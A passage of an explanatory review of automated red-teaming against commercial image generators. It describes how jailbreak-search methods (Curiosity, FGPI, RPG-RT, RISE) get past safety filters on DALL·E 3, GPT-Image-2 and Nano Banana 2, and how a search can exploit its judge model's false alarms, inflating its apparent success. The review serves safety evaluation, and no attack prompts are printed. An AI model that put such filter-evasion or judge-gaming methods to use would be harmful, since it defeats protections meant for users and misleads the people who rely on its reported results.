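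The paper's discussion doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. It states that the success rates of 30% to 50% common in recent work are "dominated by judge-calibration error, reward-hacking artifacts, and seed-local successes", where the last phrase refers to prompts that succeed because they stay close to ones people had already written. The new runs support this for the methods whose own judges still reported success. But if a service's operator keeps updating it, a failed rerun can't show that an earlier result was wrong when it appeared. As of early December 2026, none of the teams behind the rescored methods appears to have published a reply.

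### How a search exploits its judge

As with FLIRT, a search guided by a judge can keep returning to harmless pictures that the judge flags. This is most likely when real violations are rare.

Suppose a program tries 1,000 prompts on a well-protected service. Two produce real violations, and the judge recognizes one of them. Another 50 produce harmless pictures of marble statues, which the judge wrongly flags. If the program models its next 1,000 prompts on these 51 apparent successes, nearly all will be for statues. The measured success rate will climb from 5% towards 100%, even as the real one falls from 0.2% towards zero.

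The same judge's errors matter less on an unconstrained model. If 300 of the 1,000 prompts produce real violations and the judge detects half of them, the 150 real successes outnumber the 50 statues, and the search moves mostly in the right direction. A judge that worked tolerably on Stable Diffusion 1.4 can therefore steer a search in the wrong direction on a commercial service.

Curiosity's 100% success rate, with no violations according to Gemini, fits this account. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested it further by retraining the three methods with Gemini as the judge. The share of images that Gemini flagged rose from 0% to 13.0% for Curiosity, from 2.9% to 8.3% for FGPI and from 0.3% to 1.7% for RPG-RT. These increases show that the training judge matters, but not how many more real violations the methods found. Gemini both guided the training and scored the results, so part of each gain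 could come from prompts that exploit its mistakes.

Even with a better judge, the methods failed against stronger protection. The filter on FLUX.2 was OpenAI's moderation service, which gives each image a score for sexual content. Curiosity and FGPI had trained with a filter that blocked only images scoring above 0.85. When the team lowered that limit to 0.05, both methods' success rates fell to 0%, although the image model was the same. Training with the strict filter from the start also failed, because it left almost no successes to learn from. In one run, Gemini flagged only three of 1,550 images.

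### RISE's own results

RISE also used Gemini to guide its search, so its automatic rates have the same weakness. The team therefore had people review the flagged nudity images. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of its three images was a violation.

| Service | Stage | Images generated | Prompts flagged by Gemini | Prompts confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Search | 2,500 | 11.84% | 5.16% |
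| DALL·E 3 | Best instructions | 1,500 | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Search | 2,500 | 10.28% | 5.72% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Best instructions | 1,500 | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | Search | 2,500 | 2.32% | 1.52% |
| GPT-Image-2 | Best instructions | 1,500 | 5.06% | 3.27% |
| Leonardo.ai | Search | 2,500 | 46.10% | 40.1% |

People confirmed 87% of the flagged prompts on Leonardo.ai, about 65% on GPT-Image-2 and 56% to 60% on Nano Banana 2. These shares are close to Gemini's precision on the labeled sets. On DALL·E 3, people confirmed only 44% and 55%, although Gemini's precision there had been 67%. This may be because the search had begun to exploit Gemini's mistakes on that service. Without the human check, the best DALL·E 3 result would have been almost twice as high.

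The confirmed rates are probably too low, because people reviewed only the images Gemini had flagged. If Gemini missed 30% of the successful prompts on DALL·E 3, the true rate would be about 19% instead of 13.33%. The rates are also imprecise. With three images per prompt, 1,500 images cover about 500 prompts, so the 3.27% rate on GPT-Image-2 represents about 16 prompts. Sampling error alone means the underlying rate could be anywhere from 2% to 5%, and the full uncertainty is larger because all the prompts came from the same five sets of instructions.

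The highest rates also apply only after the search has found its best instructions. Across both stages, people confirmed about 8% of the prompts on DALL·E 3, 7% on Nano Banana 2 and 2% on GPT-Image-2.

RISE's rates are per prompt, while those of the rescored methods are mostly per image, so comparing them requires another adjustment. By Gemini's scoring, 1.7% of the retrained RPG-RT's images on DALL·E 3 succeeded. RISE's 24.44% of prompts corresponds to at least 8% of images, so its rate is still nearly five times as high or more. Outsiders can't fully check these results because White Circle is withholding the prompts, instructions and unsafe images to prevent misuse, though it plans to release its code and the judging criteria for three categories.

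Kharlapenko and colleagues compared methods only on female nudity, which all the services prohibit and annotators agreed on most. For four other categories, they mostly multiplied the share of flagged prompts by Gemini's precision on a labeled sample. The table gives the percentages before and after this correction.

| Category | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 51.7 / 31.0 | 33.6 / 21.3 | 69.9 / 32.9 |
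| Graphic violence | 38.1 / 19.1 | 54.9 / 20.9 | 10.1 / 5.4 |
| Self-injury | 14.3 / 11.2 | 50.5 / 47.0 | 1.8 / 0.9 |
| Suicide | 12.3 / 7.4 | 15.0 / 9.0 | 21.4 / 10.1 |

The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the violations that Gemini missed. Some of the precision figures are also based on little evidence. For hate on GPT-Image-2, one person labeled 30 flagged images and found 18 violations. With a sample that small, the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 39%, even before accounting for how often annotators disagree about hate. Still, most of the corrected rates are higher than those for nudity. A developer who tested only for nudity, as much of this literature does, would overestimate the safety of GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2.

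### What OpenAI and Google publish about their own tests

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) covers the system built on GPT-Image-2. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automatic grader marked 685 of them, or 22%, as violations. The prompt and image checks caught 658 of these. The remaining 27, or 0.9% of all images, would have reached the user.

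In the system's thinking mode, which reasons before generating an image, only 6.7% of the images were violations, but the checks caught a smaller share of them (87.5% instead of 96.1%). Undetected violations made up 0.8% of all images, almost unchanged. When the model produces fewer violations, those that remain may be harder to detect, like the images that NudeNet missed.

All these figures depend on the grader. It combined ten judgments of each image, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones. OpenAI doesn't report how well the grader agrees with people. If the grader had found only 70% of the violations, as Gemini did for nudity on DALL·E 3, there would have been about 294 more among the images it labeled safe. In the worst case, OpenAI's checks would have missed all of those too, and about 10% of the images would have been violations that reached the user. False alarms by the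 grader would make the true figure lower.

In September, OpenAI tested the same system again as a baseline for Images 2.5, and this time the system showed an unsafe image for 1.64% of the prompts, nearly twice the April figure. The increase reflects a different test, so neither number is a fixed property of the system. The newer model's rate of 1.09% was not significantly better than the baseline. In the sexual category, the rate fell from 2.07% to 0.52%, but these percentages are consistent with 193 prompts, which would make this a drop from four unsafe images to one.

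OpenAI's September baseline and RISE's results both describe GPT-Image-2:

| Category | OpenAI's fixed test | RISE, confirmed or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content / nudity | 2.07% | 3.27% |
| Violence | 1.93% | 19.1% |
| Self-harm / self-injury | 1.51% | 11.2% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 31.0% |

OpenAI's and RISE's results are close for nudity and far apart for everything else. Some gap is expected because OpenAI used a fixed list of prompts, while RISE searched for ones that worked and gave each three chances. But that difference applies to nudity too, so it doesn't by itself explain why the gap is larger in the other categories. Different definitions probably account for much of the remaining gap, especially for hate, where White Circle's own annotators agreed least. White Circle also tested GPT-Image-2 through the developer interface, which may not have the same checks as ChatGPT. Someone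 would have to apply one set of criteria to both sets of images to find out how much of the gap is real.

Google publishes less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2, lists automated tests, human red teaming and reviews before release. It gives detailed scores for image quality but no rate of unsafe images. For more on safety, it refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, whose safety results compare that model's text responses with an earlier model's.

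Outside tests partly fill this gap, but they raise the same questions about judges. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* ran Li and colleagues' T2ISafety benchmark on Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, another commercial model. It counted 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results and 40% of Seedream 4.5's as safe, and both models did worst on violence and disturbing content. Annotators often disagree about those categories, and the usual judges raise many false alarms there, so these rates aren't directly comparable to OpenAI's 1%.

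Commercial systems also change faster than researchers can test them. According to OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder*, DALL·E 3 was due to shut down on May 12, 2026, four months before *RISE* appeared, so other researchers can't repeat the paper's broadest comparison. GPT-Image-2 has had two successors since April. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced the second on November 4 and reported that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. The failure rates above can't be applied to that total, because they all come from prompts written to cause failures.
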